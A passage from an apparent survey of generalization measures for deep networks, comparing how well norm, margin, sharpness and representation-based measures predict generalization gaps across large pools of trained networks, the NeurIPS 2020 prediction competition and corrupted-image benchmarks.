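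Reversing the measure's ranking of networks would help someone who only wants to predict the gap in a similar pool of networks. It would not support the theory, under which a lower spectral complexity guarantees a smaller gap at the same confidence level. If networks with higher values reliably generalize better, the bound correlates with something that varies with good training, such as a high learning rate or more dropout, and something other than the bound must explain why those networks generalize better.

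Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the test is also weak evidence of causation. It fixes at most two hyperparameters at a time, so a third can still influence both the measure and the gap. This could be happening with distance from initialization, which has strong negative scores for dropout, learning rate and weight decay. Fixing all seven hyperparameters would not solve the problem, because every measure would then score zero. Jiang and colleagues describe Psi as only a small step toward finding causal relationships.

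### Conflicting signs and labels

The published results for the inverse margin are inconsistent. The main text reports a Psi of 0.121 and a tau of 0.124, but the appendix gives these numbers and all seven hyperparameter scores with opposite signs.

The scores for norms divided by the squared margin show which version is more plausible. Dividing the spectral product by the squared margin should usually raise its score for hyperparameters where the inverse margin has a positive score, and lower it where the inverse margin has a negative one.

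| Hyperparameter | Inverse margin, main text | Spectral product | Spectral product / squared margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.312 | −0.464 | −0.308 |
| Dropout | −0.593 | −0.724 | −0.782 |
| Learning rate | 0.234 | −0.722 | −0.702 |
| Depth | 0.758 | −0.909 | −0.907 |
| Optimizer | 0.223 | −0.197 | −0.166 |
| Weight decay | −0.211 | −0.142 | −0.148 |
| Width | 0.125 | −0.218 | −0.179 |

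All seven changes go in the direction implied by the signs in the main text. The Frobenius product agrees for six of the seven hyperparameters, all except weight decay. The positive overall score is therefore very likely correct, and a larger margin goes with a smaller generalization gap in this pool, though only weakly.

An appendix row labeled as the path norm probably shows the path norm divided by the squared margin. The row lists a Psi of 0.280 and a dropout score of −0.190, while the main text lists 0.311 and 0.270 for the path norm. In another table, which averages the results over five runs, the path norm has a Psi of 0.298 and a dropout score of 0.262, close to the main text. The path norm divided by the squared margin has 0.275 and −0.202, close to the appendix row. The Psi of 0.311 therefore probably belongs to the plain path norm. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion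 that the path norm ranks these networks fairly well.

### How far the results apply

Jiang and colleagues list several limits of their study. They varied only seven hyperparameters, and they expect that varying more would capture the causal relationships better. Their networks were fairly small and don't reflect the models used in production. All were convolutional and classified images from CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

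The results on SVHN mostly agreed with those on CIFAR-10. The path norm had a Psi of 0.294, the depth-normalized Frobenius product 0.407, the spectral measure from the origin −0.329, and magnitude-aware sharpness 0.517. But the tau of the distance from initialization changed from −0.263 to 0.177, although its Psi stayed negative at −0.220. Its score for depth rose to 0.887, and depth accounted for more of the variation in the gap on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

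The loss at which training stopped made more difference. When training on CIFAR-10 ended at a loss of 0.1 (a typical probability of about 90% for the correct class) instead of 0.01, the Psi of magnitude-aware sharpness fell from 0.516 to 0.256, and the path norm had the highest Psi of any measure, 0.345. The finding that sharpness does best therefore applies to networks trained to a very low loss.

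A measure's score also depends on which hyperparameters vary among the networks tested, so a score from one set of networks does not describe the measure in general. The depth-normalized Frobenius product had a tau of 0.418 in this study but −0.61 on the networks that Kuhn and colleagues used to test prunability. Those networks varied in dropout, where the measure's correlation has the wrong sign in both studies, but not in learning rate, batch size or optimizer, where it does well in this study.

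Two thirds of the hyperparameter combinations in the 2020 comparison use dropout, while Dziugaite and colleagues trained all their networks without it. Their results for depth on CIFAR-10 also differed, with no measure scoring much better than a coin flip on average. But both studies found that the path norm did well on average and spectral measures did poorly.

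## Retests that look for the worst case and for shifted data

Psi is an average, so a measure can score well on it and still order networks wrongly every time under certain training conditions. Dziugaite and colleagues object to the 2020 comparison for this reason. They treat each measure as a small theory of generalization, and argue that a theory should predict reasonably well in every setting it is meant to cover and should be judged by the setting where it predicts worst.

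They don't expect a theory to cover every possible setting, and place useful theories between two extremes. An estimate from held-out data is accurate, but it depends on every detail of one trained network and gives no information about any other. A VC bound ignores nearly all of those details and mispredicts the effects of width and depth. A good theory would give up some accuracy to depend on fewer details.

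### The robust sign-error

To find failures, Dziugaite and colleagues compared networks within "environments", which are pairs of hyperparameter settings that differ in one hyperparameter. For example, one setting might have two blocks of layers and the other three, with the same width, learning rate, dataset and number of training images. They trained ten networks with each setting, changing only the random seed, so each environment contains 100 pairs of networks.

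A measure's sign-error is the share of these pairs that it orders wrongly. If G and G′ are the generalization gaps of the two networks in a pair, and C and C′ are their values of the measure, the sign-error is the average of

½ · (1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)),

where sgn is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. A perfect measure has a sign-error of 0, and a measure that is always wrong has a sign-error of 1. A coin flip has 0.5 on average. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment.

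The table shows an invented measure in five environments.

| What differs | What stays fixed | Sign-error |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.001 or 0.01 | 2 blocks | 0 |
| Learning rate, 0.001 or 0.01 | 6 blocks | 0.05 |
| Training images, 6,250 or 50,000 | 2 blocks | 0 |
| Training images, 6,250 or 50,000 | 6 blocks | 0.05 |
| Depth, 2 or 6 blocks | Learning rate 0.01 | 1 |

The measure's average sign-error is 0.22, which corresponds to a Psi of about 1 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.56. That would be higher than the 0.516 of the best measure in the 2020 comparison. But its robust sign-error is 1, because it predicts the wrong effect of depth for every pair.

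Some pairs have gaps so similar that the test set can't show which is larger. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore weight the pairs. If the measured gaps differ by Δ and the test set has m images, Hoeffding's inequality implies that their order is correct with a probability of at least

χ = (1 − 2e^(−mΔ²/2))².

Each pair gets a weight proportional to χ − 0.5, or zero if χ is below 0.5. With 10,000 test images, a pair counts only if its gaps differ by at least about 2 percentage points. Environments with too few usable pairs are excluded. This filtering lowered the average sign-error of many measures but did not change the worst cases. The lower averages suggest that noise had made those measures look worse than they were.

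### Results for 24 measures

The networks were again Network-in-Network models, trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Dziugaite and colleagues used five widths (200 to 400 channels), five depths (2 to 6 blocks), five learning rates (0.001 to 0.01) and four training-set sizes (6,250 to 50,000 images). With two datasets and ten random seeds, that made 10,000 networks. They excluded 300 that did not fit their training data closely enough, then tested 24 measures, adapted from the 2020 comparison, on over 1.6 million pairs.

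All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each one always predicted the wrong order in at least one environment.

The robust sign-error can't separate the 24 measures, because a measure that fails in one of thousands of environments scores the same as one that fails in all of them. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the 90th percentile of the sign-errors, which was low for some measures, and examine each hyperparameter separately.

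The result also depends on how narrowly one defines an environment. A further test pooled all pairs with the same change, such as from 2 to 3 blocks, whatever the other hyperparameters were. The highest sign-error fell well below 1 for some measures, including the path norm divided by the margin and a measure of flatness under random noise scaled to the size of each weight. Those measures fail only for particular combinations of hyperparameters, and pooling averages those failures with the cases where the measures succeed.

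**Training-set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more training images shrink the generalization gap. Part of this success comes from how Dziugaite and colleagues define the measures, which they divide by √n, where n is the number of training images. Even the parameter count, which doesn't depend on the data, then falls as n grows. A measure gets the effect wrong only if the part computed from the trained network grows faster than √n. Products of Frobenius norms sometimes did, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same problem in a 2019 analysis designed to look for it.

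Every measure had a robust sign-error of 1 for depth, and many failed in most environments. The flatness measure with scaled noise did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 blocks but failed completely from 4 to 5. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted strongly. On SVHN, the path norm predicted the effect of depth correctly in every environment. A PAC-Bayes bound measured from the origin was wrong in only ten of the SVHN environments for depth, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and 6,250 training images.

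Every measure also predicted the effect of width poorly, but the networks all had so many weights that widening them barely changed the generalization gap. The noise filter therefore removed most of the environments that varied width.

The measures did have some predictive value across settings. In a separate test, Dziugaite and colleagues predicted the gap with a linear function of each measure, chosen to minimize the error in the worst of the 1,000 settings. Many measures beat a constant prediction, and the path norm and the flatness measures were among the best. Average errors were similar across measures, while worst-case errors differed more.

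*Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) reports similar results for some of these families, based on robust sign-errors for networks trained to full convergence. Measures based on flatness or on paths were the most robust, and those based on Frobenius norms were the least. Some spectral measures were also robust.

### The disagreement about learning rate

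Dziugaite and colleagues found that norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Jiang and colleagues, where the spectral measure scored −0.665 on learning rate, distance from initialization scored −0.718, and magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.762.

Part of the conflict may come from the term "norm-based", which covers measures that behave differently. In the 2020 comparison, for example, the sum of squared weights scored 0.174 on learning rate and the product of Frobenius norms scored 0.538. But both scores are below the one for sharpness, so the term can't fully explain the conflict.

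The formulas can't explain much either, because they are nearly the same in both studies. Dividing by √n makes no difference here, since the two networks in a learning-rate environment have the same number of training images. The architectures are also close relatives. Training differed much more:

| | 2020 comparison | Robustness study |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp | SGD with momentum |
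| Learning rates for SGD | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Learning-rate cuts | tenfold after 60,000 and 90,000 steps | none |
| Dropout | in two thirds of settings | none |
| Weight decay | in two thirds of settings | none |
| Training images | full training set | 6,250 to 50,000 |
| Pairs with nearly equal gaps | included | removed |

For SGD, the two ranges of learning rates overlap only at 0.01, so a norm could easily rise with the learning rate in one range and fall in the other. Dropout and weight decay may also matter, because both were associated with larger distances from initialization in the 2020 comparison, but neither study isolates the cause.

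### Norms as effects

A valid norm bound doesn't rule out such reversals, because a norm can correlate with the error without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues show how this happens in a support vector machine, which selects the shortest weight vector w such that y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example x with label y. The length of that vector is 1 divided by the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, so it grows from 2 to 10 as the distance shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1.

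Data with many examples near the boundary are harder to classify and tend to produce a long w. A bound that grows with the length of w can therefore reflect this difficulty.

Multiplying w by 10 after training weakens the bound but changes none of the predictions, so the error stays the same. Shrinking w wouldn't reduce the error either, and it would break the condition y(w·x) ≥ 1 that the bound relies on. The length of w depends on both the data and the training rule, so it is informative only if w is left as that rule produced it.

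The same example shows that the best explanation can depend on the setting. When there are far more examples than dimensions, VC dimension is enough to explain why the support vector machine generalizes, and any other rule that fits the data would do as well. If the number of dimensions grows and the error stays low, the margin may explain the low error, though VC dimension no longer does.

Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that accepting only causal measures could exclude some that work well in many settings. They therefore vary the hyperparameters and the data, as practitioners do, and don't alter the trained weights directly. Farhang and colleagues ran a harsher test by that standard, because they set the normalized margin directly, which broke its usual connection to training.

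### Corrupted and perturbed images

The tests so far used new images from the same source as the training images. Sora Nakai and colleagues, in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, also tested networks on degraded images. They trained a three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer ResNet and Network-in-Network models on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs each. Besides the ordinary test images, they used CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of those images, and CIFAR-10-P, which turns each one into a sequence of slightly altered frames. In the main experiments, the CIFAR-10-P sequences had 31 frames with Gaussian noise.

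For the altered images, the gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images. The measures use only the original CIFAR-10 images. The table gives Psi for some of the measures, averaged over the three architectures.

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
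| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Inverse margin | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Weight norm divided by margin | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Sharpness times distance from initialization | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Nakai and colleagues call the fourth of these measures the path norm, but for these networks they calculate it by adding the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms. This sum ranks networks in the same order as the product of the norms. Their results therefore don't test the path norm that did well in the two 2020 studies.

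The parameter count varies only among the Network-in-Network models, where its Psi was −0.05 on clean images, −0.18 on corrupted ones and −0.21 on perturbed ones. Larger networks again tended to have smaller gaps, and this tendency was stronger on the corrupted and perturbed images.

Measures that did well on clean images did not always do well on altered ones. The product of Frobenius norms had one of the higher scores on clean images but not on altered ones, while the Fisher–Rao norm and the inverse margin scored higher on altered images than on clean ones. Among the Network-in-Network models, the inverse margin had the highest Psi of any measure, 0.44 on corrupted images and 0.45 on perturbed ones. For the ResNet, its Psi was only 0.06 and 0.08.

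Margin theory requires dividing the margin by some measure of scale, but doing so here made the results worse. Dividing the weight norm by the margin gave a Psi close to zero for all three kinds of images. The weight norm tended to rank networks wrongly on altered images, and this probably cancelled out the information in the margin.

Nakai and colleagues also calculated sign-errors. When Network-in-Network models differed in learning rate, many measures ranked the models' gaps on corrupted images about as accurately as chance, or worse. Most of these measures did better when the models differed in weight decay.

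The benchmark also complicates the disagreement about learning rate. On clean images, the product of spectral norms scored −0.31 on learning rate for the ResNet and −0.33 for the three-layer network, but 0.12 for the Network-in-Network models. Those models used the same optimizers and learning rates as the 2020 comparison, where the product scored −0.722, so the choice of learning rates can't explain all the reversals. The two studies also differed in other ways. Nakai and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs and computed each spectral norm from the table of filter weights, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained to a fixed loss and used the layer's whole operation on the image.

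### Choosing a network with a small gap

Nakai and colleagues tested how useful a measure is for picking one network from many, which a correlation doesn't show. They used 26 sets of candidate networks. Each set contained networks of one architecture from one round of training, and the target was either corrupted or perturbed images. From each set, they picked the network with the lowest value of the measure, without using any corrupted or perturbed images.

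They scored each choice by its normalized regret, which is the chosen network's gap minus the smallest gap in the set, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. If the gaps in a set range from 20 to 40 percentage points and the chosen network has a gap of 25 points, the regret is 5/20, or 0.25. Regret ranges from 0, for choosing the network with the smallest gap, to 1, for choosing the one with the largest.

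The main analysis included only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 9,682 of 12,975. The last column of the table gives the results without that threshold, on 28 sets.

| Basis for the choice | Regret, loss at most 0.01 | Regret, all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness times distance from initialization | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.185 | 0.166 |
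| Inverse margin | 0.195 | 0.303 |
| Parameter count | 0.351 | 0.398 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Product of Frobenius norms (22 sets) | 0.435 | 0.153 |
| Weight norm divided by margin | 0.550 | 0.354 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.581 | 0.328 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| Distance from initialization | 0.753 | 0.590 |

Clean validation accuracy is the share of ordinary held-out images that a network classifies correctly. The best sharpness measure had a lower regret than clean validation accuracy in the main analysis (0.132 against 0.178), but the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.084 to 0.188 and 0.111 to 0.255). Each method chose a network from the best fifth of the set 58% of the time. The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they don't account for the many sets that share networks. So there is little evidence here that even the best measure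 beats clean validation accuracy.

A validation check uses images that could have served for training. Nakai and colleagues set aside 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation and trained every network on the remaining 80%. Their test therefore doesn't show how much the networks would improve if a complexity measure replaced the validation check and those images were used for training.

For most of the norms, choosing the network with the lowest value did worse than choosing at random in the main analysis. Choosing the network with the smallest distance from initialization gave a regret of 0.753, nearly twice that of random choice. Networks with low norms therefore tended to have larger generalization gaps, consistent with the negative correlations in the 2020 comparison.

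These results depend heavily on the training-loss threshold, which Nakai and colleagues did not fix in advance, and they call the rankings exploratory. Without the threshold, the average regret of the ten norm and margin measures fell from 0.504 to 0.343, which is better than random choice. A likely reason is that networks that barely fit their training data have both small weights and small generalization gaps, so a low norm helps find them.

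Finding such networks is of little use. The test ranks a network with 60% accuracy on training images and 55% on corrupted ones (a gap of 5 points) above one with 100% and 80% (a gap of 20), although the second is far more accurate on both. This may be why validation accuracy, which ranks accurate networks higher, did so much worse without the threshold.

The problem is much smaller in the main analysis. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, or 0.69. A network with an average training loss of 0.01 can therefore misclassify at most 1.4% of its training images, and choosing the smallest gap is nearly the same as choosing the highest accuracy on altered images. This makes 0.132 and 0.178 the more useful figures to compare, but the benchmark covered only small convolutional networks and artificial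 changes to CIFAR-10 images.

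## The 2020 prediction competition and tests across architectures

Researchers can easily tune a measure to the networks they test it on. Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, guarded against this by scoring measures on networks hidden from entrants. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Entrants submitted code that received a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was supposed to be higher for networks with larger generalization gaps. The code ran on the organizers' servers without internet access.

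The competition had eight tasks, each a pool of networks trained on one dataset. Entrants could download two pools, and two more determined a public leaderboard. Only the other four counted toward the final ranking. The networks were VGG-like, Network-in-Network or purely convolutional, all without shortcut connections, and the datasets included CIFAR-10, SVHN and small photographs of flowers and pets. Within a pool, the networks differed in hyperparameters such as depth, width, dropout, batch size and weight decay. Nearly all of them fit their training data almost perfectly, so, as Mouton notes, ranking them by generalization gap was equivalent to ranking them by test accuracy.

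The score was the conditional mutual information from the 40-measure comparison, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the tasks. It runs from 0 to 100 and ignores the direction of a ranking. If a measure's errors are spread evenly over a pool, a score of 2 means that it orders about 58% of pairs correctly, a score of 10 about 68%, and a score of 23 about 77%.

The established measures did poorly. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020), which describes the winning entry, reports tests of several on the two downloadable pools. The product of spectral norms divided by the margin scored 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on SVHN, and the version with Frobenius norms scored 2.8 and 4.9. A sharpness measure scored 1.8 and 15.9, and VC dimension scored zero on both.

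### How the leading entries worked

Natekar and Sharma's entry multiplied two numbers. One was the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how well a layer's activations separate the classes. For each class i, let S_i be the typical distance of its examples from their average, and let M_ij be the distance between the averages of classes i and j. The index is built from the ratios

(S_i + S_j) / M_ij.

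If two classes have spreads of 1 and 2 and their averages are 6 apart, the ratio of their summed spreads to that distance is 0.5. If the averages are only 3 apart, the ratio is 1. Natekar and Sharma averaged the ratios over all pairs of classes instead of using only the highest ratio for each class. They computed the ratios on the first layer, which made networks of different depths easier to compare.

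The other number came from mixup, a technique that blends training images. Natekar and Sharma averaged pairs of images with the same label, pixel by pixel, and counted how many of the blends the network misclassified. A network that has memorized a few mislabelled images should often make such errors, because it may not classify a blend of a real dog and a cat labelled "dog" as a dog.

The winning entry scored 22.92 on the four final tasks. Lassance, Béthune and colleagues (2020), who came third of 24 with *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs*, list the second score as 10.16 and their own as 9.99. But the winning entry was unreliable, scoring 44 on the flowers, 9 on Fashion-MNIST and zero on the downloadable CIFAR-10 pool. On that pool, computing the Davies–Bouldin index at the third-from-last layer instead of the first raised its score from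 1.8 to 25.2.

Natekar and Sharma also tried margins. They estimated the distance to the decision boundary from the margin and its gradient and divided it by the spread of the activations, as Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues had done in their regression on margin distributions. But Natekar and Sharma took a simple average instead of fitting a regression, so they needed no other networks for calibration. They also measured the distances from blended images, which scored 47.3 on SVHN, compared with 40.0 for the original images. The method averaged 13.9 on the final tasks, which would have earned second place.

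All these measures are related to the normalized margin. The Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread of a class with its distance from other classes, much as a normalized margin compares the distance to the boundary with the scale of the data. If a network misclassifies a blend of two training images of the same class, the boundary passes between them. None of the measures multiplies norms across layers, so they avoid the worst-case amplification that makes the spectral bounds large.

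In the second-place entry, *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, Aithal K, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) also altered the training images. They flipped, cropped and brightened the images, erased patches of them, and reduced them to outlines. They penalized a network whenever an alteration changed its answer, and penalized it less when the answer stayed the same but the network's confidence fell. The penalties ranged from 1 for a change in brightness to 12 for a flip combined with a change in color saturation. They set these values by trial and error, and the settings that scored 41.8 during development scored only about 10 on the final tasks.

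Lassance and colleagues connected each training example to the one with the most similar activations in the next-to-last layer. Their measure counts the connections between different classes, so it is low when nearby examples share a label. Their first version took the worst of the last three layers. It scored 32.6 on the downloadable pools, whose networks they could see, but only 0.37 on the next two. Applying the measure to blended images and using only one layer made the scores more even, at 11.2 and 13.0.

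### Testing on synthetic images

If a network's mistakes on altered training images predict its mistakes on new ones, its mistakes on realistic synthetic images should predict them even better. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*. For each task, they used the training data to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images like those it was trained on. They then used the GAN to generate a labelled synthetic dataset, and predicted the generalization gap as training accuracy minus accuracy on the synthetic images.

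The method scored between 30 and 63 on six of the competition's tasks, and on four of those it beat every measure from the top three teams. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues left out the flower and pet tasks, whose small and uneven datasets did not suit standard GAN training. They also tested the method on the three pools that Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues had built to study margins. A linear fit with two coefficients explained 99%, 92% and 99% of the variance in held-out networks, compared with 90%, 81% and 96% for the 20 margin statistics.

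The method follows the rules for a complexity measure because it uses no held-out data, but it is closer to a substitute for a test set. *Input margins can predict generalization too* objects that it does not link generalization to any characteristic of the network. The Davies–Bouldin index and the margins do describe the network's internals, but they succeeded in the competition without a supporting theorem.

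### The k-variance margin

*Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues, 2021) measures how tightly a class's activations cluster. It draws two independent sets of k examples from the class and pairs their activations one to one so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. The k-variance is the expected value of this smallest average distance. For example, if the activations are single numbers and the two sets are {0, 4} and {1, 6}, pairing 0 with 1 and 4 with 6 gives an average distance of 1.5. The other pairing gives 4.5, so this draw contributes 1.5 to the expected value.

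For activations that form tight clusters, the k-variance shrinks roughly as 1/√k. For activations that fill a d-dimensional space, it may shrink only as k^(−1/d). If d is 10, multiplying the number of examples by 1,000 would then halve the k-variance.

The bound treats the lower layers as fixed and considers only the classifier on top of them. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + (average over classes of L_c·V_c)/γ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

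V_c is the k-variance of class c, with k equal to its number of training examples. L_c is the largest rate at which the margin can change as the activations change. The natural normalized margin is therefore the margin divided by the average of L_c·V_c. A network that memorizes random labels tends to have less compact classes, so this bound can reflect label noise, unlike the input-based bounds on Rademacher complexity.

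The theorem does not strictly cover what Chuang and colleagues computed. It assumes the activations are fixed in advance, but the same data trained both the lower and upper layers. Finding L_c exactly is intractable for a ReLU network, so they used the largest gradient on the training images, which can only underestimate it. A provable upper bound on L_c based on spectral norms predicted generalization poorly.

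They also tested a version that replaces the margin with the estimated distance to the boundary and sets L_c to 1. The table compares this version, measured at the first layer, with other margins and with Natekar and Sharma's entries. The "spread" column divides the same distance by the total spread of the activations, as Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues had done.

| Networks and data | Plain margin | Spectral margin | Distance / spread | Distance / k-variance | Winning entry | Margin on blends |
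|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 13.6 | 5.3 | 19.2 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Network-in-Network, SVHN | 16.3 | 3.1 | 36.9 | 44.6 | 32.1 | 47.3 |
| Convolutional with batch normalization, CINIC-10 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 31.7 | 30.6 | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| Convolutional without it, CINIC-10 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 34.6 |
| Network-in-Network, flowers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 44.0 | 11.5 |
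| Network-in-Network, pets | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 22.0 |
| VGG-like, Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 25.1 | 21.2 | 25.9 | 20.8 |
| Average of the last four | 1.9 | 1.9 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 22.9 | 13.9 |

Dividing the margin by spectral norms lowered its average score over all eight tasks from 5.3 to 2.4. Dividing distances by a measure of spread worked much better, averaging 17.4 with the k-variance and 17.3 with the total spread, so the choice of measure hardly mattered. Chuang and colleagues report that their margins beat the earlier ones on six of the eight tasks. That count uses the best of four versions for each task, and the best version varied between tasks. Measuring the k-variance margin in the table at a deeper layer raised its score from 18.0 to 40.9 on the first task but lowered it from 30.6 to 6.5 on the third.

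They also combined the k-variance margin with accuracy on blended images. This combination did better than the winning entry on five tasks, but only one of these was among the four that decided the competition, and its lead there was only 0.02 points. Its average on those four was 10.7, less than half the winner's. So the theory led to a respectable predictor, but not the best one, and it wasn't clearly better than the older margin it resembles.

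### Scale, shape and Simpson's paradox

A single score for a pool can also hide how a measure fails. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) looked for such failures in the two downloadable pools, which together contain about 150 networks. They split each pool into groups of networks with the same depth. Within each group, mainly the batch size, dropout and weight decay varied.

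Martin and Mahoney compared two kinds of measure that can be computed from the weights alone. Scale measures describe how large the weight matrices are, and the main one is the logarithm of the squared spectral norm, averaged over layers. Shape measures describe how a matrix's eigenvalues are distributed, regardless of their size. For each weight matrix W, they compute the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values. They then fit a power law to the upper part of the distribution, with the density at λ proportional to λ^(−α).

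Doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter when α is 2 and to a sixteenth when α is 4. A low α therefore means very large eigenvalues are relatively common. Multiplying W by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100 but leaves α unchanged. Drawing on statistical physics, Martin and Mahoney theorize that good training builds up correlations among the weights at many scales, and that these correlations lower α, often to slightly above 2. Their shape measure is the average α over layers. An earlier measure, AlphaHat, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue before averaging.

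Simpson's paradox is a trend that holds in a whole dataset but disappears or reverses within its subgroups. Six invented networks, all with zero training error, show how it can affect both kinds of measure. A lower value of a measure should go with a smaller generalization gap.

| Network | Scale | α | Scale × α | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 12% |
| Deep 2 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 4.84 | 11% |
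| Deep 3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 4.56 | 10% |
| Shallow 1 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 7.20 | 20% |
| Shallow 2 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 6.93 | 19% |
| Shallow 3 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.60 | 18% |

Among networks of the same depth, the gap shrinks as scale rises, so scale orders all six equal-depth pairs wrongly. But every shallow network has a larger scale and a larger gap than every deep one, so scale orders the other nine pairs correctly. Its Kendall's tau is −1 within each depth and (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2 overall. For α, tau is 1 within each depth and −0.2 overall. The product orders all 15 pairs correctly.

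The competition's score would be 2.9 for both scale and α. The score is the lowest value over different sets of known hyperparameters, and here the lowest comes from comparing all six networks without knowing their depths. It therefore hides the fact that, among networks of equal depth, α ranks them perfectly and scale ranks them exactly backwards. This is why Martin and Mahoney did not use the score.

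In the SVHN pool, they found the paradox for both kinds of measure. Larger spectral norms went with higher test accuracy within each group but lower accuracy in the whole pool, while larger α went with lower accuracy within each group but higher accuracy in the whole pool. In the CIFAR-10 pool, each measure's trend had the same direction within groups and overall. The next table gives Kendall's tau between each measure and test accuracy, averaged over the groups. A good measure should have a negative tau, since lower values of the measure should mean higher accuracy.

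| Measure | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm (log) | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Frobenius norm (log) | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| α | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| AlphaHat | 0.11 | −0.53 |

The spectral norm has the wrong sign in every group of both pools, which fits its negative scores for most hyperparameters in the 40-measure comparison. The Frobenius norm again differs, doing nearly as well as α on SVHN, so a contrast between scale and shape doesn't fully describe the results. α is the most consistent measure, with the right sign in all ten groups, but some of these groups are tiny. One SVHN group has a tau of −0.87, but its hyperparameter settings allow only six networks, so only one of the 15 pairs is in the wrong order.

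Martin and Mahoney argue that AlphaHat succeeds because its two parts correct each other, as in the invented example. The paradox disappeared on SVHN, but within the CIFAR-10 groups AlphaHat was close to useless, and in one group it had a strong correlation of the wrong sign (a tau of 0.70). Multiplying the two measures cancels their errors only if those errors are the right size.

The fitted value of α also depends on where the upper part of the distribution is assumed to begin, and the eigenvalues in many of the competition's networks did not follow a power law closely. Martin and Mahoney leave out layers with a fitted α of 8 or more.

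### Published pretrained models

Measures that use only the weights are practical because developers often publish a model without its training data, which is needed to compute margins, prunability and most forms of sharpness. In 2021 Charles Martin, Tongsu Peng and Michael Mahoney applied AlphaHat to hundreds of published models for vision and language. According to Martin and Mahoney's summary of that study, AlphaHat predicted trends in the models' quality better than the norm measures did. Yaoqing Yang, Martin, Mahoney and colleagues later examined scale and shape measures in more detail on language-processing models.

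Such comparisons measure a model's quality by its performance on test data rather than by its generalization gap. As in the tests on corrupted images, the more accurate of two models can have the larger gap, so a measure that ranks them correctly by test accuracy puts their gaps in the wrong order. This conflict hardly arose in the competition because all the networks fit their training data about equally well.

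The difference matters even more for large language models. Finzi and colleagues noted that when a model sees each text only about once, the gap between its training and test loss is extremely small. Nearly all the variation in test loss between models is therefore also present in their training loss. A measure could then predict which language model performs best by tracking how well each one fits its training text. That would help someone choose among published models, but it would not be evidence that the measure predicts the gap, which is what the bounds limit.

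## Why norm and margin measures move when test error does not

Norm measures often ranked networks wrongly in the large comparisons, but it is hard to tell why from correlations over thousands of networks. A few studies have changed one thing at a time, such as the number of training images or the optimizer, and checked whether the measures changed with the test error. In these studies, norms responded strongly to changes that hardly affected the error.

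### Norms grow with the training set

Test error falls as the training set grows, so a bound that explains it should fall too. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this with fully connected networks trained on MNIST subsets of different sizes. The networks had depth five and 1,024 units per layer. Training used one image per step and continued until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, which kept the networks comparable.

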